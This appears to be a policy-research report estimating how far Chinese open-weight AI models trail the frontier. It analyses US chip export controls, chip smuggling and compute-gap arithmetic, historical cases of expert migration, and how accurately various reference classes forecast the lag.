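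In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which used 40,960 processors designed in China and reached 93 petaflops. It was the fastest supercomputer on the public ranking for two years, until the American supercomputer Summit overtook it. Many commentators concluded that the ban had backfired.

The ban is unlikely to have prompted China to develop TaihuLight's processor. Only 16 months passed between the ban and TaihuLight, and a new processor takes years to design. A Chinese supercomputer had used an earlier generation of the same processor family in 2011. The ban may have brought the Sunway team more money and attention, but their work was already far advanced.

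TaihuLight was also less impressive than its rank suggested. Its memory was slow, and it reached only 0.37 petaflops on a test that depends on moving data, compared with 0.58 for the older, Intel-based Tianhe-2. The ban did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade by two to three years. Its engineers had to develop a Chinese replacement for the missing Intel chips, and the upgraded machine entered the ranking in 2018 at 61 petaflops.

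The ban therefore delayed one computer by two or three years, but China kept its place at the top. This is weak evidence about AI chips, because a government can pay whatever it takes to make 41,000 processors for a prestige project, while AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips at a price and quality that let them compete.

### AI chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China. The limits covered both a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by making chips with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which it could sell legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to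 Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes how BIS tried to close such loopholes a year after the first rules.

The policy then changed direction several times.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences for top AI chips and chipmaking tools | tighter |
| November 2023 | new limits cover the A800 and H800, and Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences | tighter |
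| December 2024 | limits on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | tighter, but never enforced |
| April–August 2025 | Washington blocks Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for China, then allows it | tighter, then looser |
| November 2025 | one-year suspension of a rule covering affiliates of blacklisted companies | looser |
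| January 2026 | BIS considers applications for the H200 case by case | looser |
| November 2026 | limits on chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and licences for five more countries | tighter |

BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the two most recent relaxations. Before January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse to license the H200. From then on, an exporter could apply if an independent American laboratory tested the chips, American customers faced no delay, and shipments to China were no more than half of those to customers in the United States. BIS did not relax its policy for Chinese companies operating elsewhere, and in May 2026 it reminded exporters that these companies still needed licences (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*).

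That left a gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips that someone else owned. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from evading the controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s, and the largest training runs use many times more than that.

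Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Qualifying American companies are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 2027 to obtain a licence.

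### Smuggled and rented chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

The best public evidence is a mismatch in trade figures. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan records where a server is shipped, while China records where it was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, account for part of the gap. But the servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000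 each, which suggests that they contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing over 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. This figure is less certain than the trade mismatch because it depends on their company's private data. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about a million H100-class chips. The estimate doesn't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

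### How large the compute gap is

何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the compute, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. The American advantage in compute is therefore seven or eight to one.

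Two other estimates from autumn 2026 are similar. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, gives a ratio of roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives nine.

Chinese chipmakers have not closed the gap. Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, but its suppliers lack the most advanced lithography machines. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

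### From compute to months

A simple model converts a compute gap into a lag. Suppose the leader has r times as much compute as the follower. The follower's effective compute grows g-fold every year. After L years the follower has g^L times what it has today, and it reaches the leader's present level when g^L equals r. Taking logarithms gives

lag in years = ln r / ln g

If r is 10 and g is 7.5 (hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold), the lag is 2.30/2.01 = 1.14 years, or about 14 months. Conversely, a lag of 4 months would imply an r of 7.5^(1/3), or about 2.

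The model assumes that effective compute alone determines capability. It calculates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, whereas published lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The two calculations give the same result only if leader and follower are growing at the same rate. If the rates differ, the leader's growth rate is the right one to use for comparison with published lags.

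For 2026, r is between 7 and 9. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Better methods are commonly estimated to make training three times as efficient each year, and multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 10. Epoch AI's model data are consistent with the efficiency estimate. DeepSeek-R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4 and scored much higher with about a fifth of the training compute, so efficiency must have improved at least 2.4-fold a year.

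| Leader's compute advantage (r) | Lag if g is 7.5 | Lag if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 7 months |
| 7 times | 12 months | 10 months |
| 9 times | 13 months | 11 months |

The model predicts a lag of 10 to 13 months, longer than most measurements. Independent tests in 2026 mostly found a lag of four to eight months for open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Chinese developers are performing as if the American advantage were between two to one and five to one.

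### Why the measured lag is shorter

Part of the mismatch probably comes from distillation and whatever else followers learn from leaders. If this lets a follower get k times as much from each unit of compute, the formula becomes

lag in years = ln(r/k) / ln g

With r at 8 and g at 10, a lag of seven months implies that k is about 2.

Individual models suggest a higher value of k. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 16 times as much compute as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released three months later. Without k, the formula gives a lag of more than 14 months for that difference. The measured lag was just under seven months, counting from April 2025, when o3 reached the same score as Kimi K2 Thinking. To match the measured lag, k would have to be above 4. However, Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and figures for final training runs exclude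 the compute used for experiments. More training compute also doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, from the American company xAI, used over seven times as much as GPT-5, but it scored lower.

The inputs may also be wrong. National totals include the chips that serve customers, and American companies have far more customers. If Chinese developers rent a lot of compute abroad, the real ratio is below seven. However, the more than tenfold gap in compute spending between Anthropic and two of its Chinese rivals suggests the ratio could be higher.

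Faster progress could remove the mismatch. With r at 8, a seven-month lag requires g to be about 35. If hardware grows 3.3-fold a year, efficiency would have to improve more than tenfold, well above the usual estimate. The measured lag may also be too short, because followers tune their models to public tests and leaders hold back their strongest ones.

These explanations can all be partly true. Together they mean that forecasters can't infer the lag directly from the compute gap, or conclude from a short lag that the gap is small.

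### Do the controls hold China back?

In the model, with g at 10, each doubling of r adds 3.6 months to the lag. If Chinese developers would have had twice as much compute without the controls, the controls added about 3.6 months, and if they would have had four times as much, about seven. Chinese companies have less revenue to spend on chips than American ones, so they would probably have been behind in compute even without the controls.

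Several facts suggest that the controls work. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. The American share of new compute has risen, and Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent data centres in Malaysia if they could get equally good chips at home.

The opposing view is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient and gives Chinese chipmakers customers. In the model, the controls raise r now but also raise k, and may lower r later. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' pursuit of other kinds of progress partly to such constraints and partly to Beijing's priorities. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls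 may do more for companies such as Huawei and Cambricon than subsidies could. The Chinese government also seems to see an opportunity, since officials in Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 when Washington allowed its sale again in 2025.

There is good evidence that the controls led followers to become more efficient. DeepSeek's engineers, for instance, rewrote low-level software to work around the H800's slow connections. But such gains shorten the lag most while only followers have them. DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company can apply them to many more chips. Efficiency gains that everyone shares raise g, which still shortens the lag, but by less.

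The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to judge because the government was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before 2022, much as work on the Sunway processors began before the 2015 ban. A guaranteed home market probably helps, but Soviet industry had one for its IBM copies for two decades and remained five to eight years behind. China should do better because it has a far stronger electronics industry and competing private companies, though probably not within the two or three years that matter for a forecast of the open-weight lag.

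The lag fell from about a year to a few months after October 2022, but this is weak evidence that the controls failed, because controls act slowly. Chinese companies kept the chips they already had, could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 after that, and could rent better chips abroad. Faster progress at the frontier also shortened the lag.

If the controls do bind, their effect should build gradually. If American hardware grows 3.3-fold a year and Chinese hardware 2.5-fold, the ratio r rises by about a third each year, which adds roughly a month and a half to the lag. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the differences between tests. A sudden loss of rented compute would be easier to see. Nanos and colleagues report that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips, so if the November 2026 rule holds, the first models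 to show its effect should appear during 2027.

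## How the movement of experts shortens the lag

Governments can stop a shipment of chips more easily than they can stop an engineer from using what she knows in a new job. An expert who moves brings tacit knowledge as well as facts. Documents usually describe the version that worked, but someone who was there also knows which versions failed. She can find the fault when a copy doesn't work and train new colleagues. By contrast, Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could answer Soviet scientists' questions only through couriers.

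Experts can transfer a technology without documents, as Gernot Zippe did. Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped develop a simple gas centrifuge while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. He left in 1956 without his notes, and between 1958 and 1960 he rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory.

Knowing what failed is valuable in AI because experiments use so much compute. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 imply that experiments took about three-quarters of the project's compute. Suppose that a new recruit's experience lets a company skip a third of its experiments, so that it needs a quarter less compute overall. If the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold a year, then

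months saved = 12 × log(1/0.75) / log 10 ≈ 1.5

The one-third is invented, but the result suggests that one good recruit might save weeks or a few months rather than years.

### How to tell whether a move mattered

A success soon after an expert arrives is weak evidence that the expert caused it. Governments and companies recruit when they have already decided to spend money on a project, and the money alone might have been enough. The evidence is stronger if the same team had failed with similar equipment before the expert came. The time between that team's success and the success of the next-best team, which didn't have the expert, is a rough estimate of the time saved.

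*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) avoids the recruitment problem because the Nazi government dismissed Jewish chemists for reasons unrelated to the needs of American industry. Many of them moved to the United States, and patenting by American inventors then rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, relative to the fields of other German chemists. This is good evidence that experts spread knowledge to the people around them, although a rise in patenting can't be converted into months of lag.

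### Samuel Slater and the British bans

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its skilled workers at home. A law of 1718 made it a crime to recruit artisans for work abroad, and from 1774 Parliament also banned exports of tools for making cotton and linen cloth. It lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton-spinning mill in 1771. Americans struggled to copy it from a distance. A British court cancelled one of Arkwright's patents in 1785, partly because the description was too vague to build from. The American merchant Tench Coxe ordered models of the machines, but British officials seized them. Moses Brown, a merchant in Rhode Island, bought spinning machines from local builders but could not get them to work properly.

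Samuel Slater had spent more than six years as an apprentice to Arkwright's partner, Jedediah Strutt. In 1789 he concealed his trade and sailed for America, where he joined Brown a few months later. By December 1790 he had water-powered machines spinning yarn in Pawtucket, 19 years after Arkwright's mill opened.

Brown had money, water power and machines before Slater arrived, so this is unusually good evidence that he lacked an expert. President Andrew Jackson's later description of Slater as the father of American manufactures is harder to defend. The historian David Jeremy has shown that many British textile workers crossed the Atlantic in this period, and another of them might have helped Brown a year or two later. The mill also had few imitators at first. Albert Gallatin, the US Treasury secretary, reported in 1810 that Americans had built only 15 cotton mills before 1808 but had 87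 by the end of 1809, after a trade embargo had cut off most British cloth. Slater shortened the lag to the first working mill, but the embargo probably did more than he did to spread the technology.

### British scientists return from Los Alamos

About 20 scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos during the war. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which ended nearly all nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain. William Penney, who had studied the effects of explosions at Los Alamos, led the team that designed a British bomb. Britain tested it in October 1952.

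The veterans knew the American plutonium bomb well enough to write down its main features and improve on it, and their first device worked. But the Americans had kept the British almost entirely out of the plutonium factory at Hanford. Britain's first large reactor for making plutonium started only in October 1950, and the bomb's designers had to wait until 1952 for the material. As in the Soviet project, knowing the design saved little time because the plutonium wasn't ready.

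A comparison with France also suggests that the Los Alamos veterans saved Britain a modest amount of time. By Hymans's count, both countries took six years from the decision to the first bomb, although France had no such veterans. However, France started eight years later, when much more information was public, and some of its nuclear scientists had worked on the wartime Anglo-Canadian project. The veterans could therefore still have saved Britain a year or more.

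### German rocket engineers in two countries

In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, Rehman (2025) credits German specialists with a leading role in American rocketry. The United States brought over more than 1,600 of them under Operation Paperclip, including Wernher von Braun and about 120 members of his V-2 missile team. The Soviet Union put about 3,000 German scientists, engineers and craftsmen on trains east in a single operation, but only some of them worked on rockets, and the most senior designers had gone to the United States.

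Von Braun's team launched the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, less than three months after the government told it to go ahead. The next-best team, at the US Navy, succeeded on 17 March. By that measure, the Germans shortened the lag behind Sputnik by about six weeks, from five and a half months to just under four. They might have put a satellite in orbit a year before Sputnik with a rocket they launched in September 1956, but the government had chosen the Navy's project and the rocket's final stage carried no fuel.

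The Germans mattered less for the intercontinental missile. A company in California developed the first American one, Atlas, with the Belgian-born engineer Karel Bossart leading the design. But rivals of von Braun had also learned from captured V-2s, so the dates understate the German programme's contribution.

In the Soviet Union, German engineers helped most at the beginning. When V-2s veered far off course in test launches in October 1947, Kurt Magnus and Hans Hoch traced the problem to vibrations in the guidance system and fixed it. The Soviet copy of the V-2 flew successfully a year later. But Soviet managers kept the Germans apart from Soviet designers and had sent nearly all of them home by the end of 1953. The historian Asif Siddiqi therefore considers their influence on later Soviet rockets limited. Four years after they left, the Soviet Union launched the first intercontinental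 missile and the first satellite, ahead of the United States, which had von Braun. In this case, the priority each government gave to large rockets explains which country was first better than the number of experts it had captured.

### Qian Xuesen's return to China

Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had advised the US Air Force and interrogated von Braun in Germany. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist ties and withdrew his security clearance. They then stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 they deported him to China. Rehman recounts that Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, called the deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian became the founding figure of China's missile and space programmes.

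Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy in 1956. China launched a copy of a Soviet missile in 1960, its own medium-range missile in 1964 and a satellite in 1970. It did not test an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980, almost 23 years after the Soviet Union.

Qian probably saved China some years, but nobody can separate his contribution from Soviet help well enough to say how many. The main reason to doubt his importance is that the Soviet Union supplied missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s. Japan also launched a satellite ten weeks before China did, without an equivalent of Qian. But China kept going after the Soviet advisers left in 1960, which required people who could teach and plan. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), presents Qian as more important as an organiser and adviser than as a designer of particular rockets.

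### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Researchers who study AI can count the experts who move rather than rely on a few famous names. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of DeepSeek's authors using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
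|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the US | 9 | 13 |

Of the 49 authors with American ties in the first count, 31 had spent just one year in the United States. In the update, 70 percent of authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The 80 with American ties had the most citations, averaging 4,108 each, so they may matter out of proportion to their number.

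The counts may be wrong about these movers in particular. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found that OpenAlex often has trouble separating researchers with the same name. They found one common Chinese name listed with three unrelated sets of institutions, which probably belonged to three people. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, which are unlikely employers for DeepSeek's engineers. It also records several moves between China and the United States for the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, although he is known for a career spent in China. Mistakes like these add foreign experience that people never had, so the share of purely Chinese careers is probably higher than 54 percent.

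The count also gives all authors equal weight. DeepSeek's V3 paper listed 197 authors, including 30 who labelled data and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

### Why two studies disagree about returning

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers and then loses them. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found nearly the opposite. They tracked 100 researchers who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

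DeepSeek's author list can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers return from abroad, because it includes only people who have worked with a Chinese company and leaves out, for example, Chinese graduates who stayed at Google. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people forward from a common starting point, which is the right way to make that estimate. But their sample is small and covers people already established by 2019, so it can't show what recent graduates will do.

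An average is also of little use for estimating the open-weight lag, because the lag depends on the fastest publisher. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, now the leading open-weight developer.

Without Moonshot, the lag in hacking might have been a month or two longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the frontier, while GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the next-best team, was six to seven months behind. This estimate is rough because the tests differ and Chinese developers learn from one another's published models. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, so China also had a domestic route to the frontier.

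### More researchers stay in China

The larger change is that fewer Chinese researchers leave in the first place. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. The table combines its results with Sheehan and Zhuang's results for 2019. A researcher's origin is the country where they earned their first degree.

| Share of NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
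|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of Chinese origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China's share of the workforce rose because it trained more of the world's researchers and more of them stayed. Conference papers are an imperfect measure, since leading American companies now publish less of their work. This may partly explain why the top institution was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025.

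The United States still gains more researchers than it loses. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that in 2025 the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers and China lost a net 1,729. The United States had 30 Chinese-origin researchers for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. But this ratio leaves out people like Yang, who count as Chinese researchers working at home even if they learned much of their craft in the United States.

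### Moves between American companies

Most well-known moves in AI are between American companies. Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its Claude 3 Opus roughly matched GPT-4 in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. Google's Gemini Ultra had reached a similar level a month earlier, so the founders' move did not shorten the follower lag for that level. Anthropic later became one of the leaders.

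A company can hire experts faster than it can gain a lead. In mid-2025 Meta recruited dozens of researchers from its competitors, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. More than a year later, its Muse Spark Open still trailed the best Chinese open-weight models. The recruits may still have helped, because Meta kept its best model closed and might have been further behind without them.

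Experts who move between closed developers affect the open-weight lag only indirectly, by enabling more companies to publish a strong model. Experts can also carry ideas from Chinese companies to Western ones. Schneider and Mittelsteadt note in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, started in the field at a Chinese company's laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. They expected migration, espionage and open-source work to narrow the gap in algorithms between Western and Chinese companies. The gap did narrow, but nobody has measured how much migration contributed.

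### New limits on travel and hiring

China has started to restrict foreign travel by its own AI experts. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad. By September the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Bloomberg. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.

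The published rules are narrower. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes border regulations that took effect on 15 September and let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. In April China had also blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up in Singapore with Chinese roots.

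American restrictions mostly affect experts coming into the country. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants. Suspicion can also discourage people. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

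### Do restrictions protect a lead?

Rehman favours banning US citizens from working for Chinese AI companies, because limits on chips make little sense if a rival can hire the engineers who know how to use them. The British case offers some support for limiting cooperation. The McMahon Act came too late to affect what the Los Alamos veterans knew, but it denied Britain help with plutonium, which Britain lacked. The artisan laws are harder to judge, because nobody knows how many workers they kept at home. Slater got past them, and an English worker helped a German merchant open an Arkwright-style mill near Düsseldorf in the early 1780s.

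In AI, even a short delay before an expert joins a competitor could remove much of the value of the expert's secrets. Google DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that stop some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year. Open-weight models usually match closed ones in less time than that, so the details of a particular model would be largely out of date when the expert started the new job, though general skill and judgement would not be. Companies in California can't use such contracts, because state law makes them void.

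The case against restrictions is strongest for those that keep out newcomers. If the United States had refused entry to the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, it would have denied American training to the 10 who later went to China, but it would also have lost the 87 who stayed. Many of the 87 would presumably have worked in China instead. The refusal would have protected the American lead only if each returnee's American training was worth more to China than almost nine researchers who stayed were to the United States. That might be true of Yang, but an immigration officer could not have known which student would found Moonshot.

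The Hoover Institution adds that visa limits on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers while reducing American influence. The rising share who stay in China is consistent with this, although better jobs at home would have the same effect. China faces a similar trade-off with its travel limits, which may keep the developers of its open-weight models from leaving. According to Bloomberg, as reported by InternetUA, ambitious researchers might respond by going abroad early in their careers, before the limits apply to them.

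## How well the historical lags predict the observed gap

The typical lag in each class of earlier technologies can serve as a forecast of the open-weight lag. We can check each forecast against the actual lag in 2026, which most estimates put between three and eight months.

The size of a miss is easiest to compare as a ratio:

error = |log₂(predicted lag / observed lag)|

The error is measured in doublings. If the lag is 5 months, forecasts of 10 months and 2½ months are each off by one doubling. Measuring the error in months would favour short forecasts, because a forecast that is too short can be off by at most 5 months, while one that is too long could be off by decades.

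The scores below use an observed lag of five months, close to the geometric mean of the three-to-eight-month range (√(3 × 8) ≈ 4.9). If the true lag was three or eight months, each error changes by at most about 0.7 doublings. As a forecast, the Soviet lag of 49 months on the fission bomb is almost ten times too long, an error of 3.3 doublings. The error is 3.6 doublings if measured against the four-month average lag that Epoch AI found in early 2026.

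### Scores for five classes

| Reference class | Cases | Range | Typical lag | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State followers | six Soviet–American races | 1 to 60 months | 25.5 months | 2.4 |
| Release to the public | three cryptographic inventions and satellite images | 45 to 273 months | 137 months | 4.8 |
| Hard-to-copy hardware | Chinese stealth aircraft, engines and lithography machines | over 7 years to 34 years | about 20 years | 5.6 |
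| Commercial imitation | 46 product innovations | averages of 3.4 to 33 years, by period | 41 months | 3.0 |
| Earlier language models | GPT-3, GPT-4 and the levels that Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 matched | 2 to 33 months | 9 months | 0.9 |

These scores are rough new calculations from the cases already described. Every class except commercial imitation has six cases or fewer. The typical lag is the median, except for commercial imitation, where it is the average for products launched between 1967 and 1986. At least one hardware lag has not ended. The language-model lags come from different tests, and the GPT-3 lag would be 23 months instead of 33 if access for approved researchers counted.

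A score can depend heavily on which event counts as catching up. If the Soviet Union caught up with its fusion test of August 1953 rather than its two-stage test of November 1955, the median lag for state followers falls from 25.5 months to 12, and the error falls from 2.4 doublings to 1.3.

All four classes from outside AI predict a lag that is much too long. A guess of one year, made without any historical data, would have been off by 1.3 doublings, a smaller error than any of the four gives. The state followers come closest, and their range includes the observed lag, but the longest lag in that range is 60 times the shortest.

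The lags of earlier language models predict the observed gap best, as expected, because they are the cases most like the one being forecast. Epoch AI's 2024 report gives a similar estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the report's finding that open models trailed by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 10 months.

The two classes that predict the gap worst would become much more relevant if AI developers could no longer buy or rent chips, or if the leading publishers stopped publishing.

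### Lags measured in generations

The Soviet bomb looks more like AI after dividing its lag by the leader's development time. The US Army set up the Manhattan District, which ran the American bomb project, in August 1942, 35 months before the first test. The Soviet lag was therefore 49/35, or 1.4 times the American development time. For AI, one possible unit is the 8.5 months between OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Then

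forecast = 1.4 × 8.5 ≈ 12 months

The error falls from 3.3 doublings to 1.3.

Normalising should help because a follower that starts work when the leader finishes, and needs the same time, has a normalised lag of 1 whether the product takes years or weeks. Starting earlier or using the leader's results makes the normalised lag smaller, and a shortage of resources makes it larger. But the forecast depends heavily on the choice of development time.

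| Case | Lag | Leader's time | Normalised lag | Forecast for AI | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fission bomb | 49 months | 35 months, Manhattan District to first test | 1.4 | 12 months | 1.3 |
| Soviet fission bomb | 49 months | 88 months, first fission test to first two-stage fusion test | 0.56 | 5 months | 0.1 |
| German match for HMS *Dreadnought* | 3 to 5 years | 2 years | 1.5 to 2.5 | 13 to 21 months | 1.4 to 2.1 |
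| Chinese J-20 | 12 years | 20 years, development of the F-22 | 0.6 | 5 months | 0.0 |
| GPT-3, public availability | 33 months | 3 months, project start to trained model | 11 | 93 months | 4.2 |
| GPT-3, public availability | 33 months | 34 months, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 1.0 | 8 months | 0.7 |

The two rows for the Soviet bomb show how easily the method can be adjusted to match the observed lag. The 8.5 months for AI is the time from one product to the next, while the 35 months for the bomb is the time from the start of a project to its first product. The time between two generations of bomb would be a more consistent measure. If the next generation is the fusion bomb, the forecast is almost exactly right. But the United States also tested improved fission bombs in April 1948, 33 months after its first test, and using that interval brings the forecast back to about 13 months. Someone who didn't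 know the observed lag would have had no strong reason to choose the fusion bomb.

The unit for AI, the time between successive models, is just as uncertain. By Epoch AI's release dates, Anthropic took 2.4 months to go from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The Soviet bomb's normalised lag of 1.4 therefore implies an open-weight lag of 3 months using the first interval and 40 months using the second.

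Epoch AI's measurements show the same problem within AI. In October 2025, Epoch compared the average gap of about 7 points on its capability index to the step from o3 to GPT-5, two models OpenAI released less than four months apart. In May 2026, it compared an 8-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The lag in months hardly changed between the two studies, but the lag in generations fell from about 0.9 to 0.5 because the second pair of models was released further apart.

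Normalising therefore makes the historical cases only partly useful for prediction. It removes the forecasts of multi-year lags, which mostly reflect how slowly people build bombs and aircraft. The cases in the table that compare like with like have lags of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 generations, apart from the slower estimates for the *Dreadnought*. With a generation of 8.5 months, that range implies a lag of 4 to 13 months. This is a sensible starting point for someone without measurements of AI, but it is too wide to distinguish a good year for open-weight developers from a bad one.

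### Predicting no change

Once testers have measured the lag, the simplest forecast is that it will stay the same. Four pairs of estimates show how accurate that forecast would have been. Where a tester gave a range, the error is calculated from the geometric mean of its endpoints.

| Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024: about 12 months | Epoch AI, January to May 2026: 4 months | 1.6 |
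| Epoch AI, October 2025: 3.5 months | Epoch AI, January to May 2026: 4 months | 0.2 |
| AISI, cyber, January to September 2025: 6 to 10 months | AISI, cyber, July 2026: 4 to 7 months | 0.5 |
| AISI, cyber, July 2026: 4 to 7 months | AISI, cyber, November 2026: about 5 months | 0.1 |

Even the worst of these forecasts is more accurate than one based on any class from outside AI, and part of its error comes from a change in Epoch's method. But the comparison favors the no-change forecast, which extended only 5 to 18 months ahead and relied on an earlier measurement. No such measurement was available in 2020, just after OpenAI described GPT-3. Historical classes are most useful at that stage and lose most of their value as direct measurements accumulate.

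### Trend lines and the third of December

In June, Dborin (2026) extrapolated the lag in Artificial Analysis index scores in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December.

On the day the gap was forecast to reach zero, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier. The forecast therefore missed by about three months. The size of the miss is approximate because Raschka used a different index from the same company. The forecast can't be scored in doublings because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

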